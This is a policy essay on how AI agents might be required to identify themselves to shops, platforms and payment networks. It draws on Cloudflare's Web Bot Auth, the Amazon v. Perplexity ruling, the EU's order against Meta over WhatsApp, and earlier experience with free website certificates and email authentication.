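Other dangers in the report have little to do with honest deployers. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China describe an attacker who used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks, and such an attacker would not present a truthful bill of materials.

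For open-weight deployers, much depends on whether good American models are available before a bar on Chinese models takes effect. In the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. A small firm that had to drop Qwen could switch to a weaker American model or buy access from a closed provider. Many firms may be able to switch quickly. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though one built into a larger system could take up to six months.

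### Does openness earn an exemption?

In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) argues that open-source AI development should not get special legal treatment. If a closed developer would be liable for copyright infringement or negligence, he says, an open one should be too. Atkinson supports open-source development and is a former lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes open models.

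He would make one exception, for scientific research. To qualify, an institution would have to be a non-profit whose main purpose in the activity is research, not product development. It would have to give access only to verified researchers at non-profits, limit others to non-commercial use, and require them to share their versions on the same terms. Neither the ten-person firm nor the hobbyist would qualify.

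Atkinson writes mostly about the companies and institutes that release models, not the people who run agents on them, but his principle also applies well to the duty to identify oneself. Four hundred unwanted orders harm a shop just as much when the agent's weights were free to download, and proving one's identity is no more burdensome for a hobbyist using Qwen than for one using Claude.

He also doubts that open-source AI does much to disrupt the dominant companies. If he is right, protecting open-weight deployers would do less for competition than their supporters hope. Adoption in 2026 is some evidence against his view. AsiaOne reports that American companies are increasingly using Chinese open-weight models because the models cost less than OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools, which suggests that they now have a real alternative.

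An exemption for open weights would be poorly targeted. It would exempt Airbnb, which can afford to comply, but would not help a hobbyist who runs OpenClaw on a closed model. The costs that threaten small deployers come mostly from their size and from how often they change their agents, so an exemption based on size or on what the agent is allowed to do would help them more reliably.

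## Who decides whether an identified agent is let in?

An identifier does not give an agent the right to enter. A shop can check an agent's signature, find it valid and still refuse the agent. The company that filters the shop's traffic and the company that handles the payment can also refuse it.

### From a published key to a decision

Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, uses the signatures that Meunier and Major describe. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) adds ways for sites to find keys and learn about their owners. For the ten-person firm that buys office supplies, a visit would go like this:

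1. The firm publishes its public key in a directory, a file at a standard address on its own website.
2. It can add a card with its name, a contact address, the agent's purpose and the number of requests to expect. The firm writes the card itself.
3. The agent signs each request and gives the directory's address in a line called Signature-Agent, so that the shop, or a company that filters its traffic, can check the signature.
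4. The shop looks the address up in its own rules or in a list that it trusts. It then admits the agent, slows it down, asks for payment or refuses it.

The cryptography ends at step 3, and step 4 is a business decision. Cloudflare describes a default of admitting everyone and acting only against operators that send too many requests. A shop could just as easily admit ten well-known operators and refuse the rest.

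Cloudflare calls the lists in step 4 registries. In its proposed format, a registry is a plain text file of directory addresses. Anyone can publish a registry, even as an email attachment, and a shop can import several at once. An association of small deployers could therefore publish its own registry, but it would still have to persuade shops to use it.

Signatures can also help distinguish small deployers from others on the same hosting service. Amazon hosts agents for other companies on a service called AgentCore. In the preview version, all customers' agents signed with one key, so a shop had to judge them together. Amazon planned to give each customer a separate key, which would let the ten-person firm build its own record.

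### Cloudflare's lists

Many sites leave the decision to Cloudflare, which stands between websites and their visitors to block attacks and speed up pages. *Cloudflare’s Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* (Hogg and Hwang, 2025) reports that roughly 20% of all websites use Cloudflare. Among sites that use a service of this kind, over 80% use Cloudflare.

Cloudflare sorts the automated visitors it recognises into two classes. Verified bots work for the company that runs them, as OpenAI's GPTBot does when it collects web pages. Signed agents generally take their instructions from individual users. *The age of agents*, by Cloudflare's Jin-Hee Lee, adds that signed agents must comply with Cloudflare's policy and that the infrastructure or remote browser they use must sign their requests with Web Bot Auth. Deployers apply through a form in their Cloudflare account. Cloudflare planned to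 give its enterprise customers a setting that admits or blocks all signed agents as a group.

Cloudflare's first four signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block. Block designed Goose to run on the user's own computer, so Cloudflare evidently doesn't object to open or local software as such. But a program that anyone can download can't safely contain a shared private key, because any user could copy it. Each user therefore has to sign with her own key or send her requests through a server that signs for her.

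A hobbyist who runs OpenClaw at home would probably need her own key, a web address to publish it at, and a successful application. None of the conditions Lee lists excludes her, but Cloudflare still decides whether an agent with one user is worth approving.

Hogg and Hwang are alarmed by a different use of this position. In 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers, which copy web pages in bulk, unless they paid. It planned to let sites set a price and to handle the payments itself. Hogg and Hwang ask whether Cloudflare might block a crawler that competed with one of its partners. They give no example of this. An agent that buys one box of paper also costs a site far less than a crawler does.

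Cloudflare also has a conflict of interest over agents. It sells a remote browser for agents, Browser Rendering, and placed it in the signed-agent class. Browserbase and Anchor Browser sell similar products, so Cloudflare is judging applications from its competitors. Open registries would reduce Cloudflare's control over which agents are let in, but only at sites that change the default list.

### The standards dispute

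Cloudflare and others took the idea to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. At a meeting in July 2025, Mark Nottingham, listed as representing Cloudflare, gave the background and complained about existing methods of identifying bots. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), he said that anyone can claim to be a particular bot in the text that a browser or bot sends to describe itself, and that lists of internet addresses require operators to publish theirs.

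The IETF's leadership set up a working group on 23 October 2025, according to IESG's *WG Action* (2025). At the group's meeting in Montréal twelve days later, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell asked what problem the documents were meant to solve, and Kevin O'Connor expected the proposal's overall effect to be negative. The chairs dropped the detailed presentations and went back to the background, according to the IETF (2025) minutes.

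*Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) then set out what sites and bots might each want, without taking sides. The least controversial aim is to manage load. A draft submitted to the IETF cites a report that bots account for about 35% of traffic at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia. Some pages take a lot of computing to generate, and storing copies helps only in part. Sites usually respond by blocking the sender's internet address, often indefinitely, which also blocks anyone else who uses that address. People blocked by mistake may never learn why.

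Nottingham points out that a site can deal with excessive load by reacting to behaviour, without knowing who anyone is. This weakens the case for compulsory identity, because excessive load is the complaint that nearly everyone accepts. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), an IETF draft, proposes authenticating bots without naming them.

The dispute is about sites that want to choose among bots, for example by admitting only those on an approved list. Nottingham records the fear that a standard could lead to a web where every bot has to authenticate, which would make it harder for new bots to get started and might make some markets more centralised. Others worry about the effect on accessibility tools and on agents that people use to read the web as they like. Nottingham adds that some bots are powerful enough to dominate the sites they visit, so protecting bots doesn't always protect the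 weaker party.

Yet his draft also describes how signatures could help small operators. Sites now judge most bots by their internet addresses. If the ten-person firm rents servers and changes its hosting company, it loses the reputation attached to its old address. It may also be penalized for what other users of the new address have done. A signature would let the firm keep its reputation when it moves, as companies with their own addresses already can.

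Both effects seem likely, perhaps at different times. While few agents sign their requests, a signature can only help a firm that signs. Once most agents sign, sites can refuse unsigned requests without losing many customers, which would shut out hobbyists who have not set up a key.

Critics also expect sites to use signatures against particular visitors. The IETF slides *Mission Critical Web Data* predict that sites will block their "opponents", giving Walmart and Amazon, and governments and watchdogs, as examples. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, welcomes protection from bots that overload sites. But in June 2026 it argued that cryptographic identification would let sites shut out competitors, dissidents and anyone who has not paid, which would hurt researchers, archivists and startups most.

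The EFF's argument is strongest for public information, such as prices and news, where a site's operator has little reason to care who is reading. It is weaker for an agent that logs into an account and spends money, because a shop that accepts orders needs to know whom to contact about them.

The working group's charter answers some of these objections. IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page says the group will authenticate agents but not their users, and leaves reputation scores outside its scope. The group must also consider the burden on bots and sites, avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and address effects on the openness of the web. The group planned to submit its main specifications in April 2026 and its operational guidance in August, but the page marks neither as finished. Cloudflare lists Shopify and Visa among the companies that have already implemented the proposal.

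### Amazon v. Perplexity

Disclosure can be against an agent company's interest, as a lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an optional agent that can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) recounts that Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store. Perplexity launched Comet anyway, without the line of text that would have let Amazon see when the agent was active and block it.

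Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws. It alleged that Perplexity had disguised its Comet agent as a human shopper to get past technical barriers, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival whose product undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling. It also compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout.

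A district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet agent out of customers' Amazon accounts. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled that order. Comet runs on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Smith reasoned that because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, the user gains access to Amazon, using the agent as a tool.

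The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm unconvincing. Only one of the security risks in the declaration by Amazon's expert involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the agent "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court.

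The reasoning could help people who run their own agents. If a hobbyist runs the agent and an open-weight model at home, no outside company sends instructions, so she is even more clearly the person gaining access. The ten-person firm may be in a weaker position if its agents reach Amazon from its own servers. Smith limited the ruling to the facts before the court and left open whether an agent company could gain access through an agent it controlled more closely.

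The ruling does not oblige Amazon to let anyone in. Rijo (2026) notes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service. It could presumably close the account of a customer who breaks them. The court also didn't decide whether agents must identify themselves.

Amazon has a fair point that a shop can't manage visitors it can't recognise. But Perplexity would have gained nothing by identifying its agent, because Amazon had already said it would refuse it. A law that required agents to identify themselves, without requiring sites to admit them, would have let Amazon impose the block that the appeals court declined to order. This is one reason the AI AGENT Act would give registered agents access rights.

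### Meta and WhatsApp

Meta did not need to uncover any hidden identities to exclude other companies' assistants from WhatsApp. Ribera (2026) explains in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke had been talking to WhatsApp users openly. They connected through an interface that Meta provides for businesses.

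On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced a policy that banned general-purpose assistants from this interface. The EU's competition authority opened an investigation in December. Rival assistants lost access in January, while Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed. In March 2026 Meta offered to readmit competitors for a fee, and in May it offered a free month, according to Hancock in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

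Regulators did not accept the fee as a remedy. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), published on 9 June, announces a preliminary finding that the fee was in practice equivalent to the ban. The Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms. It had used its emergency power to impose interim measures only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom. FitzGerald notes that Italy's competition authority had also imposed interim measures.

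Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal. It complained that OpenAI and other huge companies would get free use of a product that many European businesses pay for, according to Kelvin Chan's *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029. The full decision, published in October, also rejected Meta's arguments that assistants did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressure justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

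Meta's complaint has some merit in OpenAI's case, but the same fee could bankrupt a much smaller company. Even this unusually quick intervention came about five months after the assistants lost access, and a small deployer that depended on WhatsApp might have closed by then.

The order also depended on Meta's past openness, because the Commission objected to Meta withdrawing access to something it had built for outsiders and previously let them use. FitzGerald points out that a platform that never opens up can exclude outsiders without attracting scrutiny. A shop that has always refused agents would be harder to challenge on these grounds, and harder still if it had no dominant position.

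### Who may pay?

An agent that gets into a shop still has to pay, and the card networks want to know which agents they are dealing with. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, builds on Web Bot Auth and lets a shop check that Visa has approved an agent. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, also requires agents to be registered and verified before they can use it.

The ten-person firm could apply to both, but two applications are a larger burden for it than for OpenAI. A hobbyist would have to persuade a card network to vet an agent with a single customer. A hosted service that has already enrolled could sign for her, but she would then depend on that service.

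Google took a different approach with its Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025. The user signs a "mandate" stating what the agent may buy and on what terms, and the shop can keep it as evidence that the user authorised the order. The specification is open, so a hobbyist's software can produce a mandate without Google's approval. But under the first version, shops and payment companies were expected to start with hand-picked lists of parties they trust, and an agent with a valid mandate might not be on any of them.

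A self-hosted agent can also type her card number into the ordinary checkout page, much as Safari does. This needs no enrolment, but the bank's fraud checks may stop the payment, and if she later disputes an order, there is no mandate to show what she allowed. If banks came to treat unenrolled agents as a sign of fraud, they could block these payments without any change in the law.

### Agents that work for their users

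Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that the choice of gatekeeper will shape what agents do for people. They distinguish "platform agents", which platform companies control and run in their own interest, from "agent advocates", which act only for their users, ideally on the users' own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

They expect platform agents to win by default. Platforms already have the users, data and money, and an agent that has learned someone's habits over several years is hard to leave. A platform agent can steer its user towards the platform's own products or those of paying partners. An advocate could search several shops at once, avoid advertising and make it easier to switch.

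Open weights matter to this argument because a company that rents access to a closed model can lose that access when the model's owner changes strategy. Running a model on her own machine also gives a user better grounds to believe that the agent works only for her. Kapoor and colleagues assume that few people will build agents themselves and expect open models to help mainly by letting small companies build advocates. Their plan therefore depends more on small companies than on hobbyists.

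They nevertheless want agents to carry credentials. These would describe an agent's model, abilities and tools, and link it to someone accountable, probably without showing that person's name to everyone. Agents would deal with each other through clearinghouses, independent services that guard against fraud and collusion and could require a credential to trade. Regulators would stop platforms from blocking agents and might make platforms open their interfaces to authorised agents.

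A clearinghouse would need limits on its power to refuse agents, just as platforms would. Kapoor and colleagues consider whether clearinghouses might become the new platforms, and answer that a clearinghouse would have only one function. That is not very reassuring, because Visa also has a fairly narrow function, and a shop or an agent that it refuses has a serious problem.

A serious objection is that people may prefer platform agents because they are convenient and secure. No one has worked out how to make an agent reliably loyal to its user, either, and a small company that starts by offering an agent that advocates for users may later put profit ahead of their interests. Credentials and open models can't prevent that, but they can make it easier to switch to another agent, provided that shops admit it.

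### Gatekeepers that sell agents

Amazon, Meta, Google and Cloudflare can each gain from refusing a safe agent, because it may compete with their own products. Amazon runs a marketplace and launched its own agent products in 2025. Meta controls WhatsApp and offers Meta AI. Google has built its Gemini agent into Android and Search, and shops may also adopt its payment protocol. Cloudflare rents browsers to people who build agents, though it doesn't run a shopping assistant.

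Suppose, with invented figures, that a marketplace earns $4 in commission when a rival's agent places an order. When the customer orders on the marketplace's website or through its own assistant, the marketplace also earns $1 from advertising, for a total of $5. If it blocks the rival's agent, some customers will order directly and others will buy elsewhere. Blocking is more profitable if over 80% order directly, since 80% of $5 is $4. A dominant marketplace might well keep that many. A small stationery shop that also earns $4 per order but has no advertising gains nothing from the customers who order directly and loses $4 on each one who buys elsewhere.

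Better proof of identity doesn't change this calculation, because the marketplace isn't refusing the agent out of fear. It makes refusal easier, since the marketplace can tell which orders come from a rival's agent. Google's record in search suggests that companies are tempted to favour their own services. FitzGerald recalls that Google was fined €2.4 billion for ranking competing shopping services far below its own. Such favouritism can be harder to see when an agent recommends a single product than when a search engine shows a page of results.

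A marketplace has little reason to single out a hobbyist, whose orders it would hardly notice. But it could also shut out her agent if it admits only a short list of partners to keep out a large rival. Visa and Mastercard have less reason to do this, because they earn money on a purchase no matter who made the agent. If they refuse her, it will more likely be because vetting her costs more than her payments bring in. A cheap credential that they trusted could solve that problem, but it would not persuade a marketplace that wants her to use its own assistant.

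## What did website certificates do to small site owners?

In December 2015, Let's Encrypt began issuing free, widely accepted website certificates. Before that, most site owners had to buy a certificate, and many ran their sites without one. Browsers have since made certificates nearly compulsory. There is little sign that this shut out small sites, probably because free certificates came years before browsers' strictest warnings about sites without them.

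### What a certificate authority does

A website certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a domain name such as example.com. Despite its name, it is only a credential, since nobody has assessed whether the site is honest or well run. It lets a browser and a site set up an encrypted connection, known as HTTPS, so that whoever runs a café's Wi-Fi can't read or alter what passes between them.

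When a customer opens a shop's website, the browser follows a chain of signatures, which Hurst (2026) describes in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*:

1. The shop's server sends its certificate. The browser checks that it names the right domain and has not expired.
2. The browser checks the signature on it against the key of the issuer that signed it.
3. That issuer has a certificate too, with a signature from a "root" certificate. The browser checks this signature in the same way.
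4. If the root is on the list that came with the browser, the page opens. If not, the customer sees a full-page warning.

Hurst counts 43 organisations on Chrome's list of accepted issuers (step 4). Any of them can sign a certificate for any domain, as APNIC's *Whose certificate is it anyway?* (2023) points out, so one careless issuer endangers sites that have never dealt with it.

### When certificates cost money

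*Let's Encrypt*, a paper by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, who built the service, reports that in 2015 the five largest issuers charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one domain. GoDaddy charged $69 and Symantec $399. A certificate that also covered subdomains cost $766 on average. For a hobbyist, the fixed cost of a certificate could exceed all other spending on the site.

One issuer, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, but it charged to cancel them. That became a problem when the Heartbleed security flaw forced many owners to cancel and replace certificates all at once.

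The work was a barrier too. Installing a certificate often took an administrator over an hour, and the owner had to do it again every year or so. Aas and colleagues cite a 2013 study that found only 45% of certificates were correctly configured. About 13% were so badly configured that some visitors couldn't reach the site. Owners let about a fifth of certificates lapse before renewing them.

As a result, browsers still loaded 55% to 70% of pages without encryption in 2015. Even among the about 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to 2019, 44% had no encryption at the start. Small sites were less likely to have it, partly because many of their low-cost hosting companies offered no way to turn it on.

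But a site owner without a certificate lost much less than a deployer would if shops refused her agent. Browsers still opened the owner's site, so she kept her visitors, although they went without protection.

### The domain check, step by step

The founders of Let's Encrypt took people out of the process. A program on the owner's server deals directly with the issuer's computers:

1. The program creates a pair of keys and registers the public one as an account.
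2. It asks for a certificate for example.com.
3. Let's Encrypt sends back a random string of characters.
4. The program puts the string in a file at a set address on example.com.
5. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. If the string matches, whoever made the request controls the site.
6. The program sends the public key that the site will use, and Let's Encrypt signs a certificate for it.

An owner can also put the string in the domain's DNS records, which proves control of the domain itself. The program repeats the process before the certificate expires. The EFF's version, Certbot, also configures the server. *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* (Portnoy and Warren, 2026) describes preparing Certbot to protect nearly 50 million domains.

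Automation allowed Let's Encrypt to give certificates away for free. It had 13 full-time staff in 2019 and a budget of about $3.3 million. By September 2018 it was issuing a million certificates a day, according to the history Willison quotes in *10 Years of Let's Encrypt*. At that rate, each certificate cost about a cent. Corporate sponsors supplied 83% of the money in 2018.

### Who got the free certificates

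When Let's Encrypt started, 39% of page loads were encrypted. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) reports that the figure is now over 95% in many parts of the world and that the service covers more than 700 million websites. Firefox's own figures show a smaller rise, from 39% to about 80%. In the group of 141,000 popular sites, the share without encryption fell from 44% to 14% by January 2019. According to W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market shares of SSL certificate authorities for websites*, only 2.8% of websites use none of the issuers it monitors.

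Let's Encrypt doesn't account for the whole increase, because browser makers were also pressing sites to encrypt in the same years. Its effect on small sites is clearer. In early 2019 it supplied certificates to 5% of the encrypted sites among the thousand most popular, 20% of those in the top 100,000 and 35% of those in the top million. Across the whole web, it supplied them for 58% of active names. Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues (2016) found in *No domain left behind* that Let's Encrypt was already reaching the cheaper end of the hosting market in its first year.

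Competition did not lower prices at the five large issuers, which all charged at least as much in 2019 as in 2015. They kept the customers who were willing to pay, while small sites relied on a new supplier that didn't need to charge them.

Many small owners never dealt with Let's Encrypt themselves, because about 200 hosting companies had built it into their services. One group, Unified Layer, hosted 27% of the publicly reachable names that had Let's Encrypt certificates. People who ran their own servers could also get certificates, often with a program called Certbot. In the two months that Aas and colleagues studied, Certbot ran at half of the internet addresses that requested certificates, though it requested only 16% of the certificates. A hobbyist with a server at home passed the same check as a hosting company with millions of customers. This is the best evidence so far that a near-universal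 credential need not exclude people who run their own machines.

### From option to near requirement

Browsers used to show a mark of approval, such as a padlock, for encrypted sites. Once most sites had certificates, Chrome, Firefox and others began to mark unencrypted sites as insecure instead. Since October 2026, Chrome has by default asked all users for permission before opening an unencrypted connection (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*).

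Oberoi (2026) reports in *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* that the setting had been optional since 2022 and that Chrome doesn't keep asking about a site the user has approved. A site without a certificate can therefore still reach determined visitors, but it will probably lose some of the others, even though no law requires it to encrypt anything.

This warning came nearly eleven years after the first free certificates. If Chrome had introduced it in 2014, it would have interrupted visits to most of the web, and owners would have had to pay for a certificate or lose visitors. For agents, the order could easily be reversed, with shops refusing unidentified agents before anyone offers hobbyists a cheap credential.

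The requirement also keeps getting more demanding. Let's Encrypt's certificates last 90 days, a period its founders chose to push owners towards automating renewal. The default will fall to 64 days in February 2027, according to Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026), and to 45 days by 2028. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025) attributes the change to rules that issuers and browser makers set for every publicly trusted issuer through the CA/Browser Forum. Software can easily handle eight renewals a year, but owners who renew by hand will have to remember each one.

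### What a free certificate leaves out

The domain check shows that someone controls example.com but not who they are, and Let's Encrypt avoids finding out. It keeps a public key, an email address if the owner gives one, and access logs.

A fraudster can therefore register a domain that resembles a bank's and get a valid certificate for it within minutes. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which trick people into giving away passwords, were using encryption by 2019, and many had certificates from Let's Encrypt. Aas and colleagues reply that issuers can't police websites, because a site's content changes much faster than its certificate. An issuer's only sanction is to cut off a whole domain, so a news site could be taken down over a single malicious advert. Let's Encrypt once checked applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites, but stopped for these reasons.

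That is a good defence of encryption for everyone, but it leaves a fraud victim with little information about who is responsible. The certificate identifies only a domain name, so investigators have to ask the company that sold the domain who bought it, and the buyer may have lied.

Issuers also sell certificates that carry a legal identity. For "organisation validation" they check a business's registration documents, and for "extended validation" they check more thoroughly. Staff review the documents, so these certificates take longer to get and cost more. In 2019 over 83% of the hundred most popular sites used one of these two types, which made up 18% of all certificates. Small owners mostly did without a verified legal identity, and browsers did not penalise them.

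Browsers used to show the company's name beside the web address when a site had extended validation. Customers were meant to notice if the name was missing and be more careful. Aas and colleagues cite research that users neither noticed nor understood the difference. When Google hid the name from some Chrome users in a field experiment, most measures of their behaviour did not change. Chrome, Firefox and Safari moved to drop the display around 2019. It had also offered little technical protection, since browsers treat every valid certificate for a domain alike.

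This record is weaker evidence against legal identity for agents than it looks. Extended validation failed because people overlooked a name on a screen, whereas a shop's software can read an agent's credential on every visit and act on it. Tracing someone after a fraud also doesn't require anyone to have noticed the name beforehand. But the evidence on cost still applies, because checking documents by hand stayed expensive for as long as issuers sold the service, and an agent's owner would have to pay for the same checks.

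### A concentrated market, and the companies above it

Let's Encrypt issued 54.5% of web certificates in June 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026*. W3Techs, which counts websites instead of certificates, puts Let's Encrypt at 63.9% and GlobalSign at 23.4%. Let's Encrypt's share of traffic was much smaller in 2019, when its certificates protected under 4% of new encrypted connections from test versions of Firefox, while the busiest sites used other issuers.

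Let's Encrypt is a non-profit that charges nothing, so it can't exploit its market share by raising prices, but depending on it carries other risks. As an American organization, it follows US sanctions, so it refuses people on the US Treasury's sanctions list and restricts what it offers some governments. It still serves ordinary users in nearly every country, and supplied certificates for about 792,000 names under Iran's national domain. An issuer of agent identities that interpreted the same law more strictly could exclude ordinary users in countries such as Iran.

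New certificate issuers face a much higher barrier than new websites. When the founders of Let's Encrypt looked into buying a root certificate that browsers already trusted, the price was between $1 million and $8 million. Instead, they persuaded an established issuer, IdenTrust, to vouch for them in 2014. The major browsers and operating systems had all accepted Let's Encrypt's own root by August 2018, five years after the organisation was set up.

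The companies that decide which root certificates to trust have more power than the issuers. Chrome has about two-thirds of the browser market, according to the blog Unmitigated Risk, so few site owners would want a certificate from an issuer that Chrome stops trusting.

This power has protected users. APNIC's *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026) describes how an intruder broke into the Dutch issuer DigiNotar in 2011 and obtained certificates for domains belonging to others, which made it possible to intercept Gmail. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

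Symantec was one of the largest issuers, but in 2017 Google concluded that it had supervised its certificate business badly and announced that Chrome would stop trusting its certificates in stages. Symantec sold the business to DigiCert. Of the 141,000 popular sites that Aas and colleagues tracked, 17,215 used Symantec or its GeoTrust and Thawte brands in January 2018, and 561 did a year later. DigiCert gained about 13,400 sites over the same period. Thousands of site owners had to replace certificates through no fault of their own, but they could get new ones from other issuers.

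Browser makers also detect many of the cases in which certificate issuers break the rules. Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory* finds that the browsers' own programmes detected 52% of 1,690 such cases between 2014 and 2025.

Their decisions can be sudden. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will reject certificates from issuers that use P-256 keys, a common type. This gives issuers just over three months to prepare. About a quarter of certificates depend on such keys, though most site owners will get a replacement at their next renewal without noticing.

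The rule hurts Google most, even though Google both issues certificates and makes a browser, the kind of conflict of interest that worries small competitors. Hurst, who founded Google's certificate business, calculates that Google issued about two-thirds of the affected certificates.

European lawmakers objected to leaving such decisions to a few companies, most of them American. In 2024 the EU revised eIDAS, its law on electronic identity. The revised law requires browsers to recognise website certificates from issuers that European governments have approved, and to show users the legal identity in them. Mozilla and hundreds of security researchers had warned that a government could use an approved issuer to spy on web traffic, and that browsers would not be free to remove that issuer. The final law lets browsers take precautions over a suspect certificate if they report their concerns to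 the authorities.

Both sides have a case. An issuer that Chrome drops can't appeal to a public regulator, and European voters never chose Google to decide which identities to accept. But DigiNotar had supplied certificates to the Dutch government, so official approval doesn't guarantee security, and a browser maker that must first justify dropping an issuer to officials may act too late.

### What carries over to agents

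Chan and colleagues suggested Let's Encrypt as a model for giving agents IDs. Copying it directly would add little, because it would prove only that an agent's key belongs to a domain. A shop that uses Web Bot Auth already learns roughly that when it fetches the key from the domain. The shop still doesn't know the owner's legal identity, which Let's Encrypt never offered to verify because it couldn't automate the check. Software could check legal identity cheaply where the state has already issued digital identities, as Estonia has. Elsewhere, a person would have to check a hobbyist's documents.

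Free certificates also worked because browsers treated them the same as Symantec's $399 certificates. Browser makers have good reason to do this, since people would abandon a browser that refused to open small sites. A marketplace with its own shopping assistant doesn't have that incentive, and could choose to admit only agents with an expensive credential.

Whoever keeps the list of accepted issuers for agents will have much the same power as Chrome's security team, and may also sell agents. Outsiders could test the P-256 rule because Hurst was able to download the certificates and count whom the rule affected. They would find it much harder to test a decision that a small issuer didn't check hobbyists thoroughly enough.

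## What happened when email senders and callers had to authenticate?

A visitor can still choose to open an unencrypted website, but an email or phone call may never arrive if the receiving company distrusts the sender. Small mail servers and phone companies are therefore in much the same position as an AI agent that a shop can refuse. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft made authentication a condition of reaching their users, and the US Congress required it of phone companies. In both cases proving identity was fairly cheap, and honest small operators faced other, bigger obstacles.

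### Three checks on an email

Anyone can type any address into an email's From line. Three open standards let the receiving company check it. Suppose the ten-person firm sends order confirmations from its own server, using a domain it owns:

1. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the firm publishes a list of the servers that may send mail for its domain. The receiving company checks that the message came from one of them.
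2. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the firm's server signs each message, and the firm publishes the public key that the receiving company needs to check the signature.
3. With DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), the firm publishes an instruction for messages that claim to come from its domain but pass neither check for it. The receiving company can deliver them anyway, treat them as junk or reject them.

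The firm publishes all this in its domain's DNS records and signs its messages with free software. It doesn't need an issuer, because only someone who controls the domain can change those records. A hobbyist who already has a domain pays nothing extra. Like a free website certificate, the checks show which domain sent a message but not who owns the domain.

### The bulk-sender rules

Google announced the rules for 2024 in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. It says there that it had started requiring some form of authentication on all mail to Gmail the year before, and that the number of unauthenticated messages users received then fell by 75%. Presumably some senders fixed their settings and Gmail blocked others, including spammers, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocked senders were honest.

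From February 2024, Google and Yahoo set new requirements for bulk senders, meaning domains that send 5,000 or more messages a day to their users. According to OneSignal, which sends messages for other companies, they must meet stricter authentication rules, offer a way to unsubscribe and keep spam complaints down. If they don't, Google and Yahoo may slow their mail or put it in the spam folder. AWS's *An Overview of Bulk Sender Changes at Yahoo/Gmail* describes the requirements as long-standing good practice.

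Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025, applying the same threshold to its consumer services. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* explains that a bulk sender's mail must pass both SPF and DKIM, and the sender's domain must have a DMARC record. Microsoft planned to send failing messages to the junk folder at first and reject them later.

The threshold spares most small senders the full rules, but the City of Montreal's *Changes at Gmail and Yahoo starting from February 1st, 2024* notes that some rules apply to every sender. Bulk status is also permanent, according to OneSignal. If the firm once emailed 5,000 Gmail users in a day about a faulty product, it would remain a bulk sender even after going back to fifty messages a day.

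In a survey by Mailgun, an email delivery company, 36.9% of senders were not familiar with the rules, though most bulk senders knew about them. A requirement that is free to meet can still shut out people who never hear of it, and senders may not find out for weeks that their mail is going to spam folders.

### Did authentication drive out small mail servers?

Four years before the bulk-sender rules took effect, *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery* (2020) found that about 24% of the domains it sampled already directed incoming mail to Google or Microsoft. People who run their own mail servers sometimes blame authentication for pushing everyone towards those two companies, but the timing doesn't support blaming the bulk-sender rules.

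That is a single count, so it can't show how fast mail hosting was concentrating or whether the older, voluntary use of SPF and DKIM had contributed. It also measures where domains receive mail, while authentication affects how they send it. A firm might receive mail at Google and send newsletters through another company.

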